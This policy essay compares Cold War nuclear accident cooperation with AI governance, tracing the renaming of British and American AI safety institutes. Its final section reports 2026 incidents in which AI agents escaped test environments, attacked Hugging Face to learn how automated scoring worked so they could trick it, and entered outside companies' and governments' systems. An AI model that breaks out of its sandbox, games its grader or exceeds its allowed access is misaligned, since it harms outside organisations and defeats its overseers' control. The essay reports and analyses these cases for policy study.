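Overall, governments separated civil nuclear safety from weapons and war. Most of them already regarded it as an ordinary subject, and the Soviet Union came to accept the separation. This arrangement depends on agreement about which plants are civil and which state each one belongs to. The superpowers did not dispute either point in 1986, but Russia and Ukraine have had such a dispute since 2022. In September 2026, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026), 63 countries voted for an IAEA resolution that demanded the removal of troops from the Zaporizhzhia plant and its return to Ukrainian control. The resolution passed, but only about a third of the Agency's members voted for it.

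## Why did Cold War rivals accept it?

In 1986 the superpowers agreed on which reactors were civil, but that only made cooperation possible. It does not explain why governments that distrusted each other wanted to cooperate, or why they did so after Chernobyl and not after earlier accidents. The people involved and later scholars have offered at least seven explanations:

- Fallout left countries vulnerable to one another's accidents.
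- The nuclear industries of East and West shared a reputation.
- Information about reactor accidents had little military value.
- The IAEA already existed and had guidelines that could serve as drafts.
- Gorbachev needed other governments to believe him.
- Soviet and Western specialists already knew one another.
- The new duties cost governments little.

There is some evidence for all seven conditions, so the Chernobyl case alone cannot show which ones mattered. Other accidents and dangers, where some of these conditions were missing, are a better test.

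### What the people involved gave as their reasons

Delegates in Vienna spoke mostly about fallout and the future of nuclear power. According to the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), Sudan's delegate told the special session that radiation crossed national boundaries, and Indonesia's delegate said that the future of the nuclear industry was at stake. Panama signed although it had no nuclear power plants and the IAEA had once advised it to wait fifty years before considering one.

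These speeches explain the position of small states better than that of the superpowers, which faced little direct danger from each other's reactors. Hatz summarises a 2025 argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1986 their vulnerability was less direct and came mainly through allies and the nuclear industry. Reactors had operated on both sides for decades, so this vulnerability was not new, but Chernobyl made the superpowers take it seriously.

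The evidence of Soviet motives is unusually direct because notes survive from a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, on 3 July 1986. One set, *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986), by Gorbachev's foreign policy aide Anatoly Chernyaev, records that Gorbachev complained the accident had discredited Soviet science and technology. He wanted to inform the IAEA and the world honestly, and said that "whatever is not a specifically military issue should not be kept secret", adding that the West knew the facts anyway. The energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, pointed out that foreign specialists had already modelled the accident, and asked whether the government should "present lies to the IAEA".

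How much Gorbachev needed to be credible depended partly on what foreigners could find out. He also drew his own line between civil and military matters, close to the one in the treaties.

The other set of notes shows the limits of this openness. In the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry, reports that the control rods could speed up the reaction when they began to enter the core, and that experts expected an international inspection to leave the reactor "ostracized". Soviet leaders had therefore heard about the rod fault more than seven weeks before their delegation left it out in Vienna. Gorbachev wanted foreigners to believe him, but his officials also wanted to restore the industry's reputation, which gave them a reason to withhold part of the truth.

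Soviet credibility about reactors also mattered for arms control. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Valuable Lesson in Soviet Secrecy*, Moscow's silence about Chernobyl had added to Western doubts about whether anyone could verify arms agreements. Soon after the accident, Gorbachev wrote to Blix that his proposed test ban and reactor safety both needed broad cooperation (*Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*, 1986). If Moscow wanted other governments to trust what it said about its test sites, it had good reason to be honest about its reactors.

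Gorbachev's motives explain why the Soviet Union accepted a treaty, but Western governments had asked for one before his speech of 14 May. His letter also suggested that the IAEA draw up safety recommendations, with international verification "where appropriate", but governments left this out of the treaties. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that an IAEA official said in August 1987 that Moscow was preparing to invite a team to review its plants. This suggests that Gorbachev's interest in outside review was more than a gesture.

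### Drafts, specialists and cheap duties

The existing guidelines best explain the speed of the negotiations. At the special session, the Philippine delegate complained that drafting had taken only about a month, which he thought unprecedented in treaty-making, and that governments had not had time to study the texts properly. In *History of the IAEA*, Fischer calls the pace a record for agreements between governments.

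The IAEA was also acceptable to both sides because it had little power over safety. Fischer writes that it never formally appointed the safety inspectors its 1956 Statute provided for. In 1959 and 1960 the Board kept safeguards inspections separate from safety, and in 1976 it replaced routine safety inspections with advisory visits that needed the government's consent. By 1986 neither superpower had reason to fear that a safety treaty run by the IAEA would bring inspectors to its plants.

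Contact between specialists depended on politics more than it influenced politics. According to the NRC's *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, American and Soviet experts exchanged information about reactor safety during the Cold War until the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and resumed only after Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1985. In the meantime, the two countries kept some contact through the IAEA, where experts from both still sat in the groups that wrote the guidelines.

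These contacts made it easier to work together once leaders allowed it. At a nuclear safety meeting a week after governments adopted the conventions, Lando Zech, the American regulator, chaired one session and a "Siderenko" chaired another, according to *IAEA General Conference*, a British official's report on the meeting (Hayne, 1986). "Siderenko" was probably Viktor Sidorenko of the Soviet regulator, whose work Shcherbina had criticised before the Politburo in July.

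A more recent case suggests that contact between experts is not enough to bring governments together. NTI (2026) reports that Chinese and American specialists met near Beijing in July 2026 to discuss nuclear security, at a centre their governments had opened together ten years earlier. Official cooperation on the subject had since broken down because of the two countries' rivalry.

The last explanation is that governments agreed because they gave up so little. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported on the eve of adoption that neither treaty faced serious opposition, although some governments feared that loopholes in the notification treaty could be used to excuse delay. The governments most worried about the loopholes had wanted stronger terms, and Sudan's delegate called the two drafts the least one could have expected. But governments had turned down a similarly undemanding treaty before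 Chernobyl.

### Accidents that led to no treaty

The Windscale fire and the Mayak tank explosion happened just as the IAEA was starting work. Engineers discovered the Windscale fire on 10 October 1957, while the agency's first General Conference was in session in Vienna. The British authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres around the site, and instruments in continental Europe later detected traces of the release. The Mayak explosion, known as the Kyshtym accident after a nearby town, spread contamination for about 300 kilometres across the Urals.

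Both sites made plutonium for bombs, so a full account of either accident could have revealed something about weapons production. Neither accident did serious harm abroad. The Soviet Union did not acknowledge Kyshtym until 1989. The CIA knew about it and also kept quiet, which shows that foreigners who detect an accident will not necessarily make it public. Sweden had reason to speak up about Chernobyl in 1986 because the fallout was landing on its territory.

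Three Mile Island is the closest comparison with Chernobyl, because it involved a civilian reactor and badly damaged the industry's reputation. Fischer writes that after the accident the IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended conventions on notification and assistance, but the Board preferred guidelines. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain insisted that safety was a matter for national authorities.

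A shared stake in the nuclear industry and light duties were not enough to produce the two conventions, since they had not done so after Three Mile Island. That accident had not forced any foreign government to destroy food or explain to its citizens why it had received no warning. There was also less to fix, since the American government had not hidden the accident from its neighbours.

Western governments had commercial reasons for caution too. The IAEA had long wanted a worldwide system for reporting power plant mishaps, but Fischer says it met resistance, apparently because the information was confidential and could reflect badly on a manufacturer. When the Agency proposed its safety codes in 1974, some West Europeans suspected a plan to hold back the French and German nuclear industries by imposing American standards. On these subjects, commercial rivalry within the West was as much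 an obstacle as the rivalry between East and West.

On 2 April 1979, five days after the Three Mile Island accident, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, killing at least 66 people. Most victims lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals died up to 50 kilometres away. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised its suspicions the following year, but had neither samples from the city nor fallout it could measure itself.

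Soviet officials blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk throughout Gorbachev's time in power. In 1988, two years after the Vienna meeting on Chernobyl, Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present this explanation. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Gorbachev had therefore allowed the truth about the Chernobyl reactor but not about the military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, though he had the same need for credibility in both cases.

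Two differences could explain this. First, spores from Sverdlovsk had not reached another country. Second, an honest account would have exposed a programme that violated the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had joined. Gorbachev's rule about "specifically military" secrets is consistent with the second difference, but this case is not enough to tell which mattered more.

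### When the rivals' armed forces cooperated

The superpowers also cooperated on military safety, which is hard to explain if cooperation depended mainly on the subject being civil. In the 1960s American and Soviet ships and aircraft followed one another closely and sometimes pretended to attack. The American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on consecutive days in May 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. On 25 May 1972 the two governments signed an agreement in Moscow on preventing incidents at sea.

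The agreement required captains to follow the ordinary international rules against collisions and to signal their intentions. They were not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, and each side had to announce dangerous exercises a few days in advance. The Soviet side wanted a minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused because it would have hindered their surveillance. Naval officers met privately almost every year for the rest of the Cold War to review how the rules were working.

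The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had much in common with the 1986 nuclear accident conventions. Each side could suffer from the other's accident, and signaling that a ship was about to turn revealed nothing about its weapons. But the two sides had no shared industry, and the rules followed a series of close calls rather than one great disaster. The air pollution accord that the Soviet Union and Western countries signed in November 1979 also came without a disaster.

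In September 1971 the superpowers agreed to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They accepted this duty to each other when silence might lead to a war that neither wanted, but fifteen years later they refused to give all other countries a binding promise to report weapons accidents.

The two sides also cooperated on permissive action links, which help a government keep control of its nuclear weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) cites this as evidence that prior contact between experts can be critical to cooperation. It also warns that states helping rivals with safety must take care not to make them more capable.

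### Which conditions mattered

The table compares six cases against the seven proposed explanations, and also shows whether outsiders could find out about the danger for themselves.

| Condition | Windscale, 1957 | Kyshtym, 1957 | Incidents at sea, 1972 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger to other states | Slight | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
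| Outsiders could find out | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Shared industry stake | Little | Little | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Low military value of information | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Existing forum and text | Forum only | Forum only | Collision rules | Forum only | Treaty without inspectors | Both |
| Soviet leader seeking trust abroad | Not relevant | Little sign | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
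| Experts in contact | Little | Little | Little before the talks | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Cheap duties on offer | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | No treaty | No treaty | Treaty | Voluntary guidelines | Denial until 1992 | Two treaties |

Rivals seem to cooperate on safety only when an accident on either side could harm the other and they can discuss the danger without revealing much of military value. Both conditions held in 1972 and 1986. Three Mile Island met only the second and led to voluntary guidelines. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak met neither, and Soviet officials kept denying it.

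Undemanding duties may also be necessary, since both successful cases had them, but Three Mile Island shows that they are not enough. Foreign detection ended Soviet silence in 1986 and still concerned the Politburo in July, but instruments abroad also picked up the Windscale release, and no treaty followed. A shared industry and long contact between experts helped but were not necessary, since the two navies reached their agreement without either. The existing guidelines mainly made the 1986 treaties quicker to write. Gorbachev's need for trust mainly explains how much his experts were allowed to say.

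Six cases are too few to show which of the eight conditions mattered, especially since the two successes share most of them. The cases are also not independent, because the guidelines that followed Three Mile Island became the drafts for the treaties that followed Chernobyl. Several entries in the table are judgement calls. A single treaty between rivals that lacked one of the two conditions described as necessary would disprove the claim that that condition is necessary. The cases also do not show that any set of conditions is sufficient.

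The same conditions can still be put as questions about any other technology over which states compete:

- Could an accident in one country do serious harm in another?
- Would outsiders find out about it if the government said nothing?
- Could specialists explain the causes without giving away a military advantage?
- Would one company's accident damage the others?
- Is there an organisation that both sides accept, with a text they could adopt quickly?
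- Does either government need the other to believe it on some larger matter?
- Do the specialists on each side already know one another?
- Could governments begin with duties that cost them little?

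## Why did government AI safety institutes change their names after 2024?

Governments could write the 1986 treaties quickly partly because the IAEA already existed and both superpowers accepted it. AI has no such organisation. The nearest equivalents are a few small government bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities. Most began with "safety" in their names, but Britain and the United States, whose bodies have worked most closely with the leading AI companies, have dropped the word. If governments ever cooperated on AI safety as they do on reactor safety, the staff of these bodies would probably do much of the technical work, so it matters what changed along with the names.

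### What the institutes were created to do

On 1 and 2 November 2023, representatives of 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. On the second day, the UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, launched the AI Safety Institute. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its staff would test the newest models before and after release and explore every risk "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

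The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, researching safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Its tests would cover abilities that could help criminals or terrorists, effects on society such as biased answers and manipulation, the strength of a model's safeguards, and signs that people might lose control of the model, such as an ability to deceive its operators. The institute would not regulate companies or certify any model as safe. The government noted that some of its ideas for sharing information had parallels in nuclear power.

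The British government used the word "safety" more broadly than nuclear engineers do. It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and AI security as protecting AI systems from attack. A nuclear specialist would call a terrorist's plan to misuse the technology a security problem, but the British definitions put it under safety. The institute was therefore partly a security body from the start, and ministers wrote that its scope included both subjects.

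During the summit, the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards. In a statement the UK government published with its announcement, the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the two institutes would work "in lockstep" on safety standards, testing and sharing information. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release, and late that year the two institutes published results from joint tests of a model from each company.

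Governments also linked the institutes through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the European Union. China had attended the Bletchley summit but did not belong to the network.

### Britain's institute for security

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and a partnership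 with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle said that its work "won't change".

Ten days later, the government maintained in a statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name suited the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 paper, which listed biased answers and systemic discrimination among the subjects for testing. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. The institute therefore formally dropped the subject, though it may never have spent much time on it.

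Loss of control stayed within the UK institute's scope. In the letter, Kyle cited a warning in the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" to focus on cybersecurity and crime, but this was wrong about loss of control, the risk that most resembles a reactor accident. An analyst wrote in the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) that the new name reflected a broader mandate covering safety and security, but the mandate had covered both since 2023.

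The institute's later work suggests more continuity than the press release does. In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the AI Security Institute said it tests leading models before release, informs British and allied governments, and supports research into solutions, including with more than £15 million in grants. Its Alignment Project fund pays for research on keeping AI systems under human control. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Security Institute*, the institute found that AI systems were beating researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work. It also found that a third of the Britons it surveyed had used AI for emotional support, a subject that has little to do with national security.

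The institute's funding hardly changed. Kyle's department, DSIT, budgeted £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the £240 million for those last four years came out of £2 billion for the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy.

In July 2026 a new reorganisation broke up the department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of ministers, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public sector use of AI. Officials who test AI still work beside officials who promote it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety requires governments to separate reactor regulators from promoters of nuclear power, but the AI institute has no regulatory powers that promoters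 could weaken.

### America's centre for standards and innovation

The American institute was part of President Biden's AI policy, and President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, at a Paris summit in the series begun at Bletchley, Vice President J. D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The institute's director left in February. In March, NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's outside partners and asked them to prioritize reducing ideological bias.

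*The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cited reports that the administration planned to dismantle the US AI Safety Institute. It argued that this would harm progress as well as safety, because one large accident could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had against nuclear power. The paper thus made a commercial case for safety work to a government that disliked the word "safety".

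On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with companies and test their models for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick also told it to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in rival countries' models, and to help protect American companies from regulation abroad.

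The centre's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, published that autumn, shows how these jobs can mix. Staff compared the models with American ones on performance and cost as well as security, and concluded that the Chinese models lagged on all three. The security findings may well be sound, but a foreign official who read them would know that the testers' instructions included helping DeepSeek's American competitors.

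### From AI to "super intelligence"

*Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" to remarks he made in July 2025. That December he suggested "supreme intelligence", and in September 2026 he asked his followers to vote on alternatives. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that all American documents would now use "super intelligence" (SI). The State Department then told diplomats to make the change in their documents and remarks.

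The White House issued the order a week later as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Agencies must use the new term in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, and must "not acknowledge" the old one. They need not rewrite existing regulations or contracts, according to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. NIST's web page about AI, online since 2017, is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). By mid-October the testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its second new name in about sixteen months.

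Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Samuel Hammond defends a similar use of the government's term. He argues that "artificial intelligence" covers everything from language models to spam filters, while "super intelligence" refers to persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several respects. That distinction would be useful, but the order removes it by defining "super intelligence" as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including spam filters. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition.

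The order changed the vocabulary and also came with a new way of running AI policy. On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the consumer protection and competition regulator, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead*.

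The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to make recommendations. Its work includes cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and how AI companies report breaches and hacks, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. It therefore covers much of what governments used to call AI safety, under a name that suggests American leadership.

### Did the international network follow?

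In December 2025 the network's members also renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. Members that disagreed about "safety" and "security" could all accept a name that contained neither word. The new name also describes the work they could most easily keep doing together, finding reliable ways to test models.

Most governments kept "safety" in the names of their own institutes. Japan, South Korea and Canada were still using the word when the network dropped it, and Australia had announced a new AI Safety Institute only the month before. France's institute has *sécurité* in its name, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The change therefore began in two countries and was followed by a joint body that needed both of them, rather than being a worldwide turn against "safety".

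The table sets out what changed at the British and American bodies along with their names.

| Body | Stated work | Budget | Test results published |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | Testing for misuse, effects on society, weak safeguards and loss of control | £100 million at first for its predecessor | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, since 2025 | Similar, with more on crime and no focus on bias | £66 million, then £60 million a year | Yes |
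| US AI Safety Institute, 2023–25 | Safety standards and testing | About $10 million a year | Yes, some jointly with Britain |
| CAISI, 2025–26 | Voluntary standards, security tests, opposing foreign rules | About $10 million a year | Yes, but stopped by August 2026 |
| CAISSI, since autumn 2026 | Helping to test models before release | $10 million a year | None by early November |

The British institute had more than a hundred technical staff in 2025. The American centre has always been much smaller, and it has lost people. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

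### Security, salesmanship and the politics of "safety"

Security priorities best explain the British name change. Kyle announced it at a security conference, along with new partners in policing and defence, at a time when AI models were getting better at tasks that could help attackers. He also had the economy in mind. The government's press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* repeated the observation that the government's Plan for Change did not mention "harm", "safety" or "threat". Days earlier, Britain, like the United States, had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. It may have done so partly to stay close to Washington, but the government said the text lacked practical clarity.

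The wish to break with the earlier politics of safety was much stronger in the American change of June 2025. A year later, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still credited Trump with eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". But in the accompanying order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump acknowledged that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". The administration rejected the word "safety" more firmly than it rejected the concern that AI might be dangerous.

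One reason was that "safety" had come to cover so much. In 2023 the British government used the word for both biased answers and loss of human control. People who saw work on bias as political, or as a step towards censorship, then had reason to distrust all other work called safety, including tests for biological weapons risks. Nuclear safety never had this problem, because nobody used the term for the social effects of electricity.

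The second American change was mainly promotional. The Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to improve public opinion of AI, and cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter limits on it and 73 per cent would oppose a data centre in their community. Trump told reporters that "the other word is a fake word", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Elon Musk agreed to rename his AI company, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the new term on a call with investors. The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens by claiming that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it.

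### The defence of the security label

One argument for a security label is that it focuses a small institute on work few others can do. Such an institute cannot test for every harm, and other departments can study bias at least as well. But few organisations outside government can judge whether a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would work, because that requires knowing which steps most amateurs fail at, and that knowledge is often secret. The UK government made this argument in 2023, when it wrote that only governments could run tests that touch on national security.

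In early 2026 the institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. His background probably helps the institute get access to classified expertise. But the institute was already planning to draw on defence and intelligence specialists when its name contained "safety", so it hardly needed the new name for that.

The argument about money is weaker. The British budget fell slightly after the change, and the American one stayed at about an eighth of the British. But the security label may have helped the institutes survive. Both outlasted the governments that created them, Sunak's and Biden's. An incoming minister can more comfortably keep a predecessor's project after giving it a new name and a purpose that the minister's own party likes.

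### Informal orders and unpublished reports

The main objection to the "security" label is that it narrows what an institute studies and makes its findings harder to trust. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* makes the first point in its title. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was more worried about the quality of the tests. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, she warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could lead to systems being approved for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships.

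Recent events in the United States strengthen this objection. On 12 October 2026 CNA relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House. There they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

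*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) cites two former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The article also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had begun asking about this in August, so publication stopped before the centre took its latest name and before the reported plan to move its officials. Nobody has publicly explained why it stopped.

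Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael showed a push to treat model safety as a national security matter that requires executive discretion and secrecy. This is close to what Wæver meant by securitization. Others told the AP that working more closely with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both views may prove right, since a centre with more influence inside the government could still share less information outside it.

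Either way, foreign partners have lost some ability to check the institutes' work. In 2024 the British and American institutes could publish a joint test, and other governments could read how they had done it. If the American centre's reports now go only to the White House, allies have to rely on private briefings and rivals have nothing to check. Britain's statement to Parliament in February 2025 promised to share research with allies and called on "the democratic world" to keep its lead in AI, which gave governments outside that group little reason to regard the British institute as neutral.

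The British institute kept publishing after adding "security" to its name, while the American centre, which has neither "safety" nor "security" in its name, has stopped. This suggests that secrecy depends less on an institute's name than on who controls publication. The American centre's staff cannot promise a foreign colleague that they will be free to publish their findings.

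## Does AI have anything like fallout, or an industry that stands or falls together?

The institutes in London and Washington were set up to test AI models for dangers that few people outside a laboratory had encountered. In 2026 several companies admitted that their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction, had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. These break-ins provide some evidence on two questions from the nuclear case. The first is whether an accident in one country can seriously harm another, since rivals seem unwilling to sign a safety agreement without that risk. The second is whether one company's accident damages the others, since shared damage of that kind brought reactor operators together.

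### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one unreleased, on cybersecurity problems, some so hard that the test's designers suspected they were impossible. The agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an American company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two research organisations that studied the agents' records, METR and Redwood Research, concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers.

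The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several passwords and keys, but that the company found no sign of tampering with the models the public downloads. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement.

The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected it through its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wrote to ask whether the intruder had accessed its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to look closer, and on 20 July they found that the agents were their own. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July.

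A duty to notify, like the one governments accepted in the 1986 Early Notification Convention, would not have helped Hugging Face that week. That duty depends on reactor operators knowing when something has gone wrong. Soviet officials knew about Chernobyl and kept quiet, but OpenAI did not know there was anything to report because its monitoring had failed.

Other victims did not notice the intrusions. Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude model had got into three companies' systems during tests and that none of them had detected it, according to iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data*. In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had entered government websites, including one for Medicare statistics. On 15 October India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, announced that agents from several AI developers had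 entered the live systems of Indian organisations and read confidential records. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that in every case the developer, not the victim, had found the intrusion. CERT-In did not name the developers or the victims. In their own tests, British researchers counted 19 unsanctioned actions by OpenAI and Anthropic agents that involved real outside systems, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*.

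### How the break-ins compare with fallout

Wind and rain determined where Chernobyl's fallout landed, and the United States and the Soviet Union were hardly exposed to each other's reactors. An AI agent can reach a server on another continent as easily as one in the next building, so the United States and China are exposed to each other's AI accidents directly, as well as through allies and the industry's reputation. In terms of reach alone, AI meets the condition of mutual vulnerability better than reactors did.

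But an organisation can often keep AI agents out of its systems, whereas Austria could not keep out Chernobyl's fallout. According to The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, CERT-In blamed the Indian breaches on familiar failings, such as credentials left exposed in public code. A government worried about a rival's agents can spend money on its own defences, and may prefer that to an agreement. Governments had no such defences against fallout beyond iodine tablets and rules on milk.

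AI accidents are also harder for outsiders to detect. Moscow could not stop fallout on a worker's shoes from setting off the alarm at Forsmark. In India, only the developers knew about the break-ins, so the government learned only what they chose to tell it. The developers that have publicly admitted such cases are American. Chinese developers may have had fewer accidents or disclosed fewer, and foreign governments have little means of telling which.

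Even when a victim notices harm, it may not be able to tell who is responsible. Sweden could tell from the caesium in its air filters that the fallout came from a reactor, and from the wind roughly where that reactor was. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions but could not identify the model that had carried them out. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an automatically generated entry in its public list of AI incidents, is dated 20 July, the day before OpenAI came forward. Readers abroad could learn from it that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not whose agent it was.

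The uncertainty matters more between rivals, because an accidental intrusion looks like a deliberate one. Nobody in 1986 thought Moscow had sent the cloud on purpose. If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese ministry's computer systems, officials in Beijing would have good reason to suspect spies, and an American assurance that it was only a test would sound like an excuse. In this respect the danger is closer to the warship collisions that led to the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea than to Chernobyl, because each side feared that the other would mistake an accident for an attack.

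The largest difference so far is in severity. None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone, while Chernobyl emptied towns and gave thousands of children thyroid cancer. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a 2024 Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compared the Hugging Face attack to Three Mile Island in an interview with Channel 4 News, as a warning of something worse. The comparison is discouraging for diplomacy, because Three Mile Island led to a new industry body in the United States but only to voluntary guidelines between governments. It is also imperfect, because the reactor's release stayed local while the agents' intrusions reached India and Australia.

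CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) stresses that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face and predicts that similar attacks will follow. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". If she is right, AI may not have an interval like the seven years between the nuclear industry's first serious warning and its worst accident.

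### Models that nobody can recall

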